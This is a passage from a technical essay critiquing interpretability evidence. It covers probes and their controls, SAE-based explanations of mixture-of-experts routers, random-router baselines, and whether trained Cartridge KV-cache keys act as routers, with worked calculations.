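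The choice of text matters as much. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined single neurons in BERT, an early transformer. In one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 suggested a pattern related to song titles, but its top sentences among 58,645 from Wikipedia had nothing to do with them. Many neurons and linear combinations of neurons showed a consistent, readable pattern within each dataset, but the pattern changed from one dataset to the next. The paper recommends using several datasets, which for a cache gate means including at least some text from outside the collection that suggested the description.

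### Code or semicolons?

Suppose the description fits new text, and the researcher wants to know whether the gate responds to code or just to semicolons. She checks 1,000 passages (again invented) for both.

| | Contains a semicolon | No semicolon |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 490 | 10 |
| Prose | 10 | 490 |

Suppose a gate opens on 95% of passages with a semicolon and 5% of those without, regardless of anything else. It opens on 93% of the code and 7% of the prose. A gate that responded to code itself with the same reliability would open on 95% of the code and 5% of the prose. Only the ten pieces of code without a semicolon and the ten pieces of prose with one separate the two explanations, and these passages are unusual. The code might all be configuration files, and the prose might all come from contracts.

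Constructed inputs break the correlation between semicolons and code. She prepares 250 passages for each cell, for instance by deleting semicolons from JavaScript, where most are optional, and by joining sentences of prose with semicolons. She then measures how often the gate opens.

| | With semicolons | Without semicolons |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 96% | 91% |
| Prose | 12% | 6% |

Averaged over the rows and columns, code raises the rate by about 85 percentage points and semicolons raise it by 5 or 6, so the semicolon explanation fails. But brackets and indentation still occur together with code, and she would have to vary each of them in the same way to test them. Adding or deleting semicolons is an intervention on the text, so it shows what affects the gate but not how the gate affects the model's output.

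### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from recorded vectors. It can score well on held-out text because the vectors make the property easy to read, or because the classifier is powerful enough to infer the property from something else in them, such as the word's identity.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to tell these apart. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "the" might always count as a plural noun. Random tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on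 the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing the two tasks also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make word identity easier to read, which helps with both tasks.

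That explanation exposes a weakness in control tasks. If a representation makes word identity easy to read, it helps the probe memorise, so the control score no longer measures the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that poses the probing task as a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on a random-tag control, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

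A random-label control does not rule out confounds such as semicolons. A probe that identifies code by its semicolons does well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it counts as highly selective. The control has to match the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning recover the correct answer when an experimenter patches them in. Earlier states recover it more often, so a probe could score well using only a state's position in the chain. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a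 randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

Even a well-controlled probe can point in a direction that the model does not use. An ordinary least-squares probe has the weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1} c,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $c$ is their covariance with the target. Along a principal direction, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. A direction with variance 4 and a genuine covariance of 1 gets a weight of 0.25. A nearly constant direction, with variance 0.001 and a chance covariance of 0.002, gets a weight of 2. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that such probes do concentrate on low-variance directions. The covariance there is no larger than sampling error and disappears on a second set of prompts, and swapping activations along these directions does not change the output as it should. Penalising large weights reduces this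 pull, but the paper is careful not to promise that a penalised probe finds the directions the model uses.

### Predicting a router's choices

A probe tests for a property that somebody has thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) supplies a large set of candidates instead. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary:

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

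TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the others to zero, and training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column $d_f$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Researchers usually name a feature by reading its top examples, with all the weaknesses of that method.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used SAE features to explain expert routers. A layer has far fewer experts than text has narrow topics, so each expert has to handle several. They hypothesise that an expert's topics are mostly unrelated, which they call superposed specialisation. They contrast this with the domain specialisation hypothesis, under which an expert handles related topics, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery.

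They give two reasons to expect unrelated topics to activate the same expert. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Second, training usually penalises a router for using experts unevenly, so if a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the penalty pushes the router to spread one subject's tokens across all the experts.

Their main model was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI whose routers pick 4 of 32 experts for each token. Its SAEs have 131,072 features per layer, of which about 64 or 128 are active on a token. For each expert they trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict from the active features whether the router would choose that expert. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted choices that were real) and recall (the share of real choices it predicted):

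$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Macro-F1, the average F1 score over experts, was 0.73 at layer 12. Predicting from the current and previous token gave 0.36, and predicting from the 128 most active coordinates of the residual stream gave 0.59.

The 0.73 is for that one layer, and macro-F1 ranged from 0.44 to 0.79 over the five layers tested. The lowest score came from layer 16, where the SAE reconstructs the stream worst and the plain coordinates predict better (0.56), so the score partly measures the quality of the dictionary. It is unsurprising that features predict the router, because the router's scores are a linear function of its input, and any description that preserves enough of that input must predict its choices. However, the SAE takes its input from the stream just before the layer's attention, so it misses what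 attention adds before the router.

### From features to an explanation

To decide which features matter to an expert, Lasy and colleagues start from the margin by which the router selects it,

$$m_i(x) = h_i(x) - \tau_i(x),$$

where $h_i$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i$ is the fourth-highest score among the other experts. A positive margin means that the expert is in the top four. They then estimate the contribution of feature $f$ as

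$$c_{if}(x) = z_f \; d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i(x),$$

which is approximately how much the margin would shrink without the feature. If a feature has activation 3 and its direction raises the margin by 0.3 per unit, it contributes 0.9. For an expert with a margin of 0.6, removing the feature would then lower the margin to −0.3, and the expert would drop out. This is an estimate of an ablation (the removal of a component to see what changes), calculated from a gradient. It ignores the possibility that a different expert becomes the threshold.

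A feature's final score is its average positive contribution on tokens that go to the expert, minus the same average on tokens that don't. A simpler method, which needs no text, ranks features by the angle between $d_f$ and the expert's row in the router. That ranking predicted routing less well when the researchers kept only a few features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar failure for a probe that separates true from false statements. The SAE features best aligned with the probe's weights were not the ones that mattered most to the model's answers, and some changed the probe's reading but had little effect on the output. A ranking that also took account of how active each feature was recovered many more of the features that did matter. That analysis rests mainly on one probe.

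Lasy and colleagues turned the top 45 features of each expert into a written explanation. For each feature, they gave a language model passages in which the feature was active and the router chose the expert, and passages in which the feature was active but the router did not choose the expert. The contrast helps the model describe when the router chooses the expert, which is a narrower condition than the feature being active. A second language model then used the explanation to judge new passages, 15% of which contained tokens routed to the expert.

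The explanations reached an average F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, against 0.30 for a list of the 100 tokens most often routed to each expert. On the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B, the explanations scored 0.60 and the token list 0.34. The token list is a very weak baseline, since always answering yes scores 0.26 when 15% of the examples are positive. A stronger baseline, a language model that reads whole passages routed to the expert without SAE features, scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. The features therefore improve F1 by about 0.07, and at 0.49 the explanations still produce many errors.

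### What eleven clusters can show

The argument for unrelated topics depends mainly on a count. Lasy and colleagues took each expert's top 20 features, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. At layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, an expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters on average. They take one coherent domain to predict 1 cluster. If features landed in 50 equally large clusters at random, the expected number would be

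$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6 .$$

So an expert's features are more alike than a random set, but they come nowhere near a single cluster.

Both reference points are uncertain. The random expectation of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. If five clusters held half of all features and the other 45 shared the rest, it would drop to 13.4, and much of the apparent coherence would disappear. A count of 1 is too strict a standard for coherence. Each token goes to 4 of 32 experts, so with a balanced load an expert handles an eighth of all tokens, the equivalent of about 6 of 50 equally common clusters. An expert that took six neighbouring medical clusters would be highly coherent but still have a count of 6. The count also doesn't measure how far apart the clusters are, so anatomy and diseases add as much to it as anatomy and spices.

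The selection rule may also raise the count. Lasy and colleagues assign each feature to at most one expert, the one with the highest score for it, although the router sends every token to four experts. Suppose experts A and B both respond to the same 20 medical features, and A scores slightly higher on all of them. A receives the whole set and looks coherent. B loses its 20 best features and gets the next ones on its list, which may come from any cluster. The rule could also lower the count, by removing common features for punctuation or function words that would otherwise appear in every expert's list and spread over several clusters. Recounting with shared features allowed would show whether the rule raises or lowers the count overall.

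Some of the other evidence does not depend on the rule. At layer 20, the routing prediction rises from 0.28 with one active feature per token to 0.79 with all 128. This shows that many features matter, but a purely medical expert would also respond to many. Lasy and colleagues also compared 16 sources of text, such as code and medical papers, and found that most experts receive tokens from most sources at or below the rate at which those tokens occur overall. This is evidence against experts specializing in whole sources, though some experts have strong preferences. The written explanations are perhaps the most persuasive evidence. For example, one expert at layer 12 receives words for bruises and other injuries, program notation, the endings of brand names, and the names of electronic components. On balance, the claim that experts seldom specialize in one subject is well supported, but the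 figure of 11.3 is a poor measure of how far they are from doing so.

None of this shows what the expert does with those tokens. The router's weights determine when an expert runs, and the expert's own weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. An expert could receive tokens about bruises and diodes because both need the same operation, or because it applies a separate operation to each. Lasy and colleagues leave this question open. One of their comparison methods examines the expert's output, using the passages where that output is strongest and the words it promotes. The method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b, but the score measures how well it predicts the router's choice, so it isn't evidence that the method describes the output poorly. Studies that read output directions, such as those of geometric routers, address function directly.

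### A router that learned nothing

A frozen random router is a useful check on such explanations. Its weights keep their random starting values while the rest of the model trains. Although the weights are random, the router always sends the same vector to the same expert.

In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) used this control in single-layer transformers. The model receives a three-digit number, ones digit first, and writes the number plus 7. In the versions with experts, a router picks one of four experts for each token. After training, every version was 100% accurate. The researchers then set the output of the MLP or expert layer to zero and measured the share of the four output digits that the model still got right.

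| Layer after attention | Accuracy with its output set to zero |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MLP | 11.9% |
| MLP as small as one expert | 23.7% |
| Four experts, learned router | 44.3% |
| Four experts, frozen random router | 49.1% |

In the models with experts, attention had taken over more of the computation, whether or not the routing was learned. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that the split into small experts causes the shift, with no detectable contribution from learned routing. "No detectable" is the right wording because there were only five training runs of each kind and results varied between runs. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the two routers extends from 12 points in favour of learned routing to 21 points against it.

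The result concerns where the computation happens in one small task, and it does not show that learned routing is useless. On another task, adding two numbers modulo 113, all five models with a learned router reached 99% accuracy within about 10,000 passes through the training data. With a random router, four of five models reached that accuracy, after 25,000 to 40,000 passes, and the fifth was still at chance accuracy when training stopped.

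The learned routers in the add-7 experiment had also specialised. In some runs, one expert received nearly all the digits that needed +7, though the pattern varied a lot between runs. Removing the main +7 expert lowered accuracy by an average of 0.31 on +7 digits but only 0.07 on +1 digits. The expert was therefore correlated with the operation and affected it, but it would be wrong to infer that this specialisation caused the work to move into attention.

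The same control would help to interpret the clusters in gpt-oss-20b. A random router is also a linear function of the stream, so SAE features would predict many of its choices, and the features that favoured an expert would be an arbitrary mixture of topics. Even a router that had learned nothing about topics would therefore probably produce a high cluster count. Lasy and colleagues reject inefficient routing as an explanation for the diverse features because mixture-of-experts models perform well, but Smithline and Mascioli cite earlier work in which random assignment to experts competed with learned routing. Comparing a trained router with a frozen random one in the same architecture would show how much of the pattern comes from learning.

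### Depth, distance and the top of the stack

With bracket sequences, unlike language, we know in advance which variables a model needs. In a balanced sequence such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. *Depth* is the number of brackets open after each symbol, here 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. *Distance* is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

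In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on bracket sequences. The models almost always chose the right closing bracket, even when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. In the basic model, probes on the residual stream predicted depth and distance, with correlations to the true values of 0.67 and 0.35 respectively. In harder versions with more bracket types or deeper nesting, the depth probe explained 71% to 89% of the variance.

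The researchers then removed the directions that the probes had found. Removing the depth directions from the harder models did not change accuracy. In the basic model, they compared removing the probe's distance directions with removing the same number of random directions.

| Directions removed (of 64) | Accuracy lost, probe's directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
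| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |

The next experiment interfered with attention. At a closing bracket, the second-layer head gives about 98% of its weight to the top of the stack. The harder models rely on this connection, since blocking it cut their accuracy by 0.967, while blocking a random connection cut it by 0.014.

The models may still use depth and distance at an earlier step than the one probed. Sharma and colleagues took the vectors for their probes from the final block, where the second layer's attention has already fetched the matching bracket, so removing a direction there tests only whether the remaining steps need it. They also removed the corresponding directions from the second layer's queries and keys. The attention weight on the top of the stack then fell by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on whether they removed 8, 16 or 32 dimensions. They conclude that the attention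 mechanism probably uses this geometry. However, removing up to half of a 64-dimensional space is a heavy intervention, and they compare the damage with that of the earlier ablation, not with the effect of removing random query and key directions.

The gap is clearest for the top of the stack. A probe on the residual stream identifies it with 100% accuracy, yet removing the probe's direction does far less damage than blocking the attention connection. So a probe can find the variable that the task depends on and still give a direction that the model doesn't depend on for that variable. The result held in a simple test of subject–verb agreement with the same kind of model, where blocking the connection from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the first layer also contributed. These tasks all require the model to retrieve one token, which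 suits attention, and Sharma and colleagues expect that the gap could be smaller where a model has to combine several variables.

### When a correlation is enough

A probe can be useful for detection even if the model doesn't use the direction that the probe measures. If the probe's score rises whenever a conversation becomes dangerous, an operator can act on it.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that its probes matched or beat monitors built from small language models of about a billion parameters, using a tiny fraction of the compute. The probes also worked as a first filter, since sending a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain gave the same performance as sending it every case.

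The reply is sound if the claim is only about detection. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) points out that much work on detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) assumes that the probe's direction also helps to cause them, so that changing it would correct them. The paper tested detection and correction with the same direction in the same models, and found that the direction could be used to detect hallucinations but not to correct them. It also compares probes with simpler methods that use only the model's output, since a detector that offers no insight into the mechanism has to compete with them on accuracy and compute.

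Detection does need a correlation that holds in the text where people will use the detector. A code detector that relies on semicolons fails on Python, and anyone who wants to evade it can leave the semicolons out. A test on held-out text from the same source cannot reveal these failures. In the bracket models, a depth probe trained on sequences of up to 64 tokens had a correlation of 0.67 on ordinary test data but only 0.18 on sequences of 128 tokens or more. The model itself still matched more than 99% of the distant brackets.

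## Can routing be inferred from cached keys?

A Cartridge has no input of its own, so researchers cannot collect passages that activate it, as they can for a router or a gate. They can instead examine its trained keys and values, and the keys might show how the Cartridge directs queries to its contents. Diaz (2025) concluded in *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES* that the keys act as stable routers that Cartridges for different documents can share, and that the values hold the content.

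### From a document to a trained cache

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) wanted to reduce the memory needed to answer many questions about one long document. Llama 70B needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a 128,000-token text. Their method trains a cache of $p$ positions, where $p$ is far smaller than the document's length, and keeps the model frozen.

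The model writes its own training text. The software shows it a piece of the document, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, with a generic instruction such as to ask for a summary. The model writes a question and then answers it. For a conversation $x$ about a piece $c$, the Cartridge $Z$ learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(Z) = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\left(F(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i}) \,\|\, F_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

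$F$ gives the model's next-token probabilities with the piece in context, and $F_Z$ gives them with the Cartridge in its place. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two agree. On average across several benchmarks, the resulting Cartridges matched the model with the full document in context and used 38.6 times less memory. A simpler method, training the cache to predict the document itself, produced Cartridges that could recite the text but answered other questions badly.

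A Cartridge's accuracy depends heavily on how it is initialized. On LongHealth, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about the records of fictional patients, a Cartridge that started from random vectors reached 29.9%. Starting from the keys and values of random tokens gave 51.3%, and starting from those of the first $p$ tokens of the records gave 55.3%. Diaz's explanation is that the keys of real text already route queries well, so training can concentrate on the values, whereas after a random start it has to learn both at once. The comparison can't confirm this, because a random start replaces the keys and the values together.

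### What Diaz measured

Diaz trained a Cartridge of 2,048 positions on LongHealth for Llama 3.2 3B, saved it every 96 steps over 3,072 steps, and measured how far the key and value vectors turned between checkpoints. The values often turned about ten times as far as the keys, and the values kept turning late into training. Diaz also compared a LongHealth Cartridge with one trained on the annual report of the chip company AMD. The keys of the two Cartridges had high cosine similarity, while the values differed most in the layers where they had turned most.

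The remaining measurement summarises each layer by its singular values. Diaz stacked a layer's keys into a matrix with one row per key, computed how strongly the rows spread along successive perpendicular directions, and divided each result by the largest. During training, the curve of these results hardly changed for the keys but rose for the values, so the values came to use more of the available dimensions. The pattern appeared in Llama models from 1 to 8 billion parameters and in the Qwen3 family, although Diaz does not claim statistical significance for the smallest Qwen models.

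All of these are observations of a trained object, and each can be explained without routing. The angle by which a vector turns depends on its length as well as on how far training moves it. A sideways shift of 0.5 turns a vector of length 2 by 14° and a vector of length 20 by 1.4°. Adam, a popular optimiser, tends to move every number by a similar amount per step, regardless of the size of its gradient. If keys are ten times as long as values, that alone would produce a tenfold difference in rotation. *LowRAM* (Delgado, Hazard and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary KV caches, notes that keys and values differ in scale, but Diaz doesn't report key or value lengths.

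High cosine similarity between two sets of keys also needs a baseline. Delgado and colleagues cite earlier findings that the energy of keys is concentrated in relatively few directions. Suppose every key in a head has length 20 and shares the same component of length 19, plus an individual component perpendicular to it. Two keys whose individual components are perpendicular to each other still have a cosine similarity of $19^2/20^2 = 0.90$. The informative baseline would be the similarity between keys at different positions in one Cartridge.

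The singular values are weaker evidence than either. Rotating all of a layer's keys in the same way leaves their singular values unchanged but can completely change how the keys match the model's queries. In Diaz's comparison of starting points, the spectrum of a Cartridge's keys also stays close to where it began when the Cartridge starts from random vectors. Diaz takes this stability as a sign that the keys failed to learn any useful routing.

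### How much can five degrees matter?

Suppose the lengths and the baselines all turned out in Diaz's favour, and the keys really did turn by only a few degrees. Attention could still change a lot, because the softmax is exponential in the score. Take a query of length 10 and a key of length 20, each with 128 numbers, at an angle of 60°. The score is

$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{128}} = \frac{10 \times 20 \times \cos 60^\circ}{11.31} \approx 8.84 .$$

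If training turns the key 5° towards the query, the angle becomes 55° and the score rises to 10.14. The old and new keys have a cosine similarity of $\cos 5^\circ = 0.996$, which looks like no change on a heatmap. But the key's attention odds (its weight divided by the combined weight of all other positions) grow by a factor of $e^{1.30} \approx 3.7$, so a key that received 5% of the attention now receives 16%.

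The direction of the turn matters as much as its size. If the same key turns 5° in a direction perpendicular to the query, the score drops by only 0.03 and the odds fall by about 3%. The cosine similarity between the old and new keys is the same for both turns, so a researcher can't tell from the keys alone whether the routing changed. They have to compute the attention weights with queries the model actually produces and compare them before and after training.

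### Swapping the keys

Besides observing, Diaz ran one intervention, training one Cartridge on LongHealth and another on a different text, then building a hybrid with the LongHealth values and the other Cartridge's keys. This is a finer intervention than patching a whole cache between a base model and its fine-tuned version, which moves keys and values together. For the Llama models the keys came from the AMD Cartridge, and for Qwen3 they came from a Cartridge trained on the text of the original *Cartridges* paper. Each model answered 200 LongHealth questions, and guessing would get about 40 right.

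| Model | Correct with own keys | Correct with swapped keys | Correct with both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 68 | 34 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 57 | 28 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71 | 57 | 40 | 20.2 |

Diaz describes the loss as mild and reports that the hybrids still beat both guessing and the model without a Cartridge. Whether the loss is mild depends on the baseline. Guessing would give 40 correct answers. Of the correct answers above that number, the swap removed 8 of 36 for the larger Llama, 3 of 20 for the smaller one, and 14 of 31, or nearly half, for Qwen.

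Similar totals also hide large changes in which questions were answered correctly. With swapped keys, the larger Llama got right only 34 of the 76 questions it had originally answered correctly, plus 34 that it had previously missed. If the software samples its answers at random, some of these changes would occur without any swap, and running the original Cartridge twice would show how many.

Diaz instead tests whether the overlap is larger than chance. If the 68 correct answers fell at random among the 200 questions, the expected overlap with the original 76 would be $76 \times 68 / 200 = 25.8$. The observed 34 is significantly higher ($p = 0.0156$), and the excess is larger for the other two models. Diaz treats a significant overlap as part of the definition of transferable keys.

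But correct answers never fall at random, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose 50 of the 200 questions are easier, and the original Cartridge gets 36 of them right and the hybrid 34. On the other 150, they get 40 and 34 right. The totals are 76 and 68, as observed. Even if the two have nothing in common beyond the difficulty of the questions, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{36 \times 34}{50} + \frac{40 \times 34}{150} \approx 24.5 + 9.1 \approx 33.5 ,$$

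almost exactly the 34 that Diaz observed. Questions of uneven difficulty are also likely in this benchmark. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, gave LongHealth questions to Qwen3-8B without any patient records, and it chose the right option 37.5% of the time, well above the guessing rate of 20%.

Qwen's overlap is harder to explain this way. If neither version did worse than guessing on any question, differences in difficulty could raise the expected overlap to about 31 at most, but Diaz observed 40. Models do fall below the guessing rate when a wrong option is attractive or when they favour one letter, so difficulty and shared habits might still explain the overlap. The hybrid and the original also share the same values, which should make their answers similar whatever the keys do. Comparing each version's answers with those of the model without a Cartridge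 would give a fairer baseline than the chance calculation.

### What the swap replaced

All the Cartridges in this experiment started from the same text, a Wikipedia article about gradients. If $K_0$ stands for the keys of that article, the two trained sets are

$$K_A = K_0 + \Delta_A, \qquad K_B = K_0 + \Delta_B ,$$

where $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the changes that training made. By Diaz's own measurements both changes are small, so $K_B$ is close to $K_0$. Replacing $K_A$ with $K_B$ therefore nearly restores the keys with which the LongHealth Cartridge began.

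The experiment supports the modest claim that, at this stage of training, most of the Cartridge's advantage over guessing in the Llama models does not rely on the specific changes that training on LongHealth made to the keys. This may not hold for a finished Cartridge. Diaz trained for 512 steps and states that the best Cartridges in the original study had four to six times as many, so these keys had less time to change. The result also doesn't show that the keys learned a routing scheme common to two tasks, since they may share only the article about gradients.

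A few more hybrids would have separated these possibilities. Each keeps the trained LongHealth values and changes only the keys.

| Keys under the trained values | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The initial keys $K_0$ | Training the keys added little |
| The trained keys, shuffled among positions | It matters little which key goes with which value |
| Random vectors of the same lengths as the trained keys | The keys need not come from text at all |
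| Trained keys from a Cartridge with a different starting text | Keys are shareable beyond a common origin |

Shuffling the keys is the most direct test of whether the module acts as a router. It preserves the set of keys and its singular values, and breaks only the link between each key and its value. If accuracy stayed high, the model would probably be using something like an average of the values, rather than using the keys to direct queries to particular values. If accuracy fell sharply with shuffled keys but not with the initial ones, that would be good evidence that the routing matters and was present from the start.

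Diaz also suggests that Qwen's loss is larger because its keys vary more from layer to layer, which may make them more specialised and so less transferable. This is tentative, since only three models were tested and Qwen's new keys came from a different text than the Llamas' did.

### What a prefix cannot do

Diaz connects the findings to a theorem by Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024). As Diaz reports it, a trained prefix cannot change the relative attention among the content tokens, which are the real tokens that follow the prefix. The result follows from the softmax in a few lines. For a query $q_t$, let $C$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores of the content keys $k_u$, and let $P$ be the same sum over the prefix keys $z_j$:

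$$C = \sum_{u \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d}}, \qquad P = \sum_{j} e^{q_t \cdot z_j / \sqrt{d}} .$$

Without the prefix, content token $s$ receives the weight $A_{t,s} = e^{q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}} / C$. With the prefix, the numerator stays the same and the denominator becomes $C + P$, so the new weight is

$$A'_{t,s} = (1 - \lambda_t)\, A_{t,s}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{P}{C + P} .$$

Every content weight shrinks by the same factor. If three content tokens had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the prefix takes half of the attention, they end up with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first still gets twice as much as the second. The output of the head becomes

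$$y'_t = (1 - \lambda_t)\, y_t + \lambda_t \sum_j \beta_{t,j}\, w_j ,$$

where $y_t$ is the output without the prefix, $w_j$ are the prefix values, and $\beta_{t,j}$ is the share of the prefix's attention that goes to position $j$.

The theorem applies to one layer, with the queries and content keys held fixed. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training prefixes for mathematical and scientific reasoning, points out that a prefix changes its layer's output, which deeper layers use to compute their queries and keys. A prefix can therefore indirectly reorder attention among the content tokens from the second layer onwards.

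Diaz presents the key swap as experimental support for this theory, but the equation holds for any prefix keys, including random ones, so no outcome of the swap could have contradicted it. The equation also does not determine how the prefix divides attention among its own positions, which the router claim depends on. The shares $\beta_{t,j}$ depend entirely on how the query matches the prefix keys, and training can set those keys freely.

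Gupta and colleagues give an example in which the keys have to be trained. Tokens of two classes need different outputs, and a prefix with two positions stores one output in each value. Keys left at an arbitrary starting point would not match each token to the right value. The theorem still applies to this task.

The same algebra gives a simpler reason why values would change more than keys. A head's output is a weighted average of values. If training changed only the keys, the head could only produce new mixtures of the initial values, which came from an article about gradients. Such mixtures are unlikely to contain a patient's ibuprofen dose, so the values have to change whether or not the keys route well. In the prefixes that Gupta and colleagues trained, the values typically had 70% to 90% of their energy outside the main directions that the base model's own values use.

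### Training with frozen keys

If the initial keys are good enough, a Cartridge should train well with its keys frozen. Diaz proposes training with frozen keys as future work, partly because software could then keep one set of keys in memory and exchange only the values. This would be a stronger test than the swap, since the values could adapt to the frozen keys.

Success would be hard to interpret without a comparison with frozen random keys of realistic length. With frozen keys, the prefix contributes $\sum_j \beta_{t,j} w_j$, where each $\beta_{t,j}$ is a fixed function of the query, so training the values resembles fitting a linear regression on 2,048 fixed features per head. Many sets of features might work, even arbitrary ones, provided that they respond differently to different queries. A learned expert router needs a comparison with a frozen random one for the same reason.

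*Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) describes Attention Matching, a method close to frozen-key training. It keeps a selection of the document's original keys and fits new values to them, along with biases that adjust attention. In the paper's experiments, it was competitive with Cartridges in answering questions about the document, but Cartridges did better on the longer tasks, especially at high compression. So original keys can support a useful compressed cache. The comparison doesn't measure what trained keys add, because the two methods also fit values differently. Attention Matching reconstructs the attention of the full cache by least squares, while Cartridges are trained to imitate the model's answers.

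### Twenty Cartridges at once

When several Cartridges are loaded together, the keys have to match each query to the right document as well as the right position. Eyuboglu and colleagues concatenated pairs of separately trained Cartridges for companies' annual reports, and the model predicted answers about both companies better than with one Cartridge alone. Hardalov and colleagues later tried a harder case, with one Cartridge for each of 20 LongHealth patients.

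| Training | Accuracy, right Cartridge only | Accuracy, all 20 loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Each Cartridge separately | 73.6% | 26.0% |
| Jointly, 10 active in training | 78.9% | 56.4% |
| Jointly, 20 active in training | 79.0% | 77.8% |

Performance drops sharply when separately trained Cartridges are used together. They score 26.0%, below the 37.5% that the model scores with no records. Joint training includes other patients' Cartridges as distractors in one example in four, which removes nearly all of this drop.

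Part of the difficulty is the number of competing Cartridges. If all 20 match a query equally well, the right one receives 5% of the attention that goes to Cartridges. For it to receive 95%, its exponentiated scores must sum to 361 times the sum for each competitor, since $361/(361 + 19) = 0.95$. This is a score advantage of $\ln 361 \approx 5.9$, over four times the gain from the 5° turn in the earlier example. Training a Cartridge alone does not reward such an advantage, because no other Cartridges are present.

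The collapse counts against a strong version of the router claim, in which keys from real text would direct queries correctly without further learning. But it doesn't show that the keys are at fault. The values of irrelevant Cartridges might also be unusually harmful when they enter the mixture, and joint training changes both keys and values.

Hardalov and colleagues conclude from accuracy scores that after joint training the model attends selectively to the right Cartridge. When they loaded random subsets of Cartridges, the model scored 78% to 87% on patients whose Cartridge was loaded and 27% to 31% on the rest, and the order of the Cartridges made no difference. These results are good evidence that each patient's information is stored in that patient's Cartridge. They are only indirect evidence about attention, since the model could also attend to many Cartridges whose values training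 had made harmless. A swap like Diaz's could help separate these explanations by combining the jointly trained keys with the separately trained values, and the reverse, to see which combination still works with all 20 Cartridges loaded.

### When the question has nothing to do with the document

A good router should also ignore the stored content when it is irrelevant. Laguna and colleagues loaded Cartridges and then tested the model on unrelated general-knowledge and instruction-following questions. Cartridges disturbed the model more than the uncompressed document did. Some responses attributed invented quotations to the document or claimed that it supplied the answer. Methods that delete part of the ordinary cache and keep the rest unchanged did much less harm, and Attention Matching fell in between.

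The order is suggestive, since the methods that keep the original keys disturb the model less. However, the methods that delete entries also keep the original values, and Attention Matching has new values but less fidelity to the document. The formula for the head's output makes the ambiguity precise. The prefix changes the output by

$$y'_t - y_t = \lambda_t \Big( \sum_j \beta_{t,j}\, w_j - y_t \Big),$$

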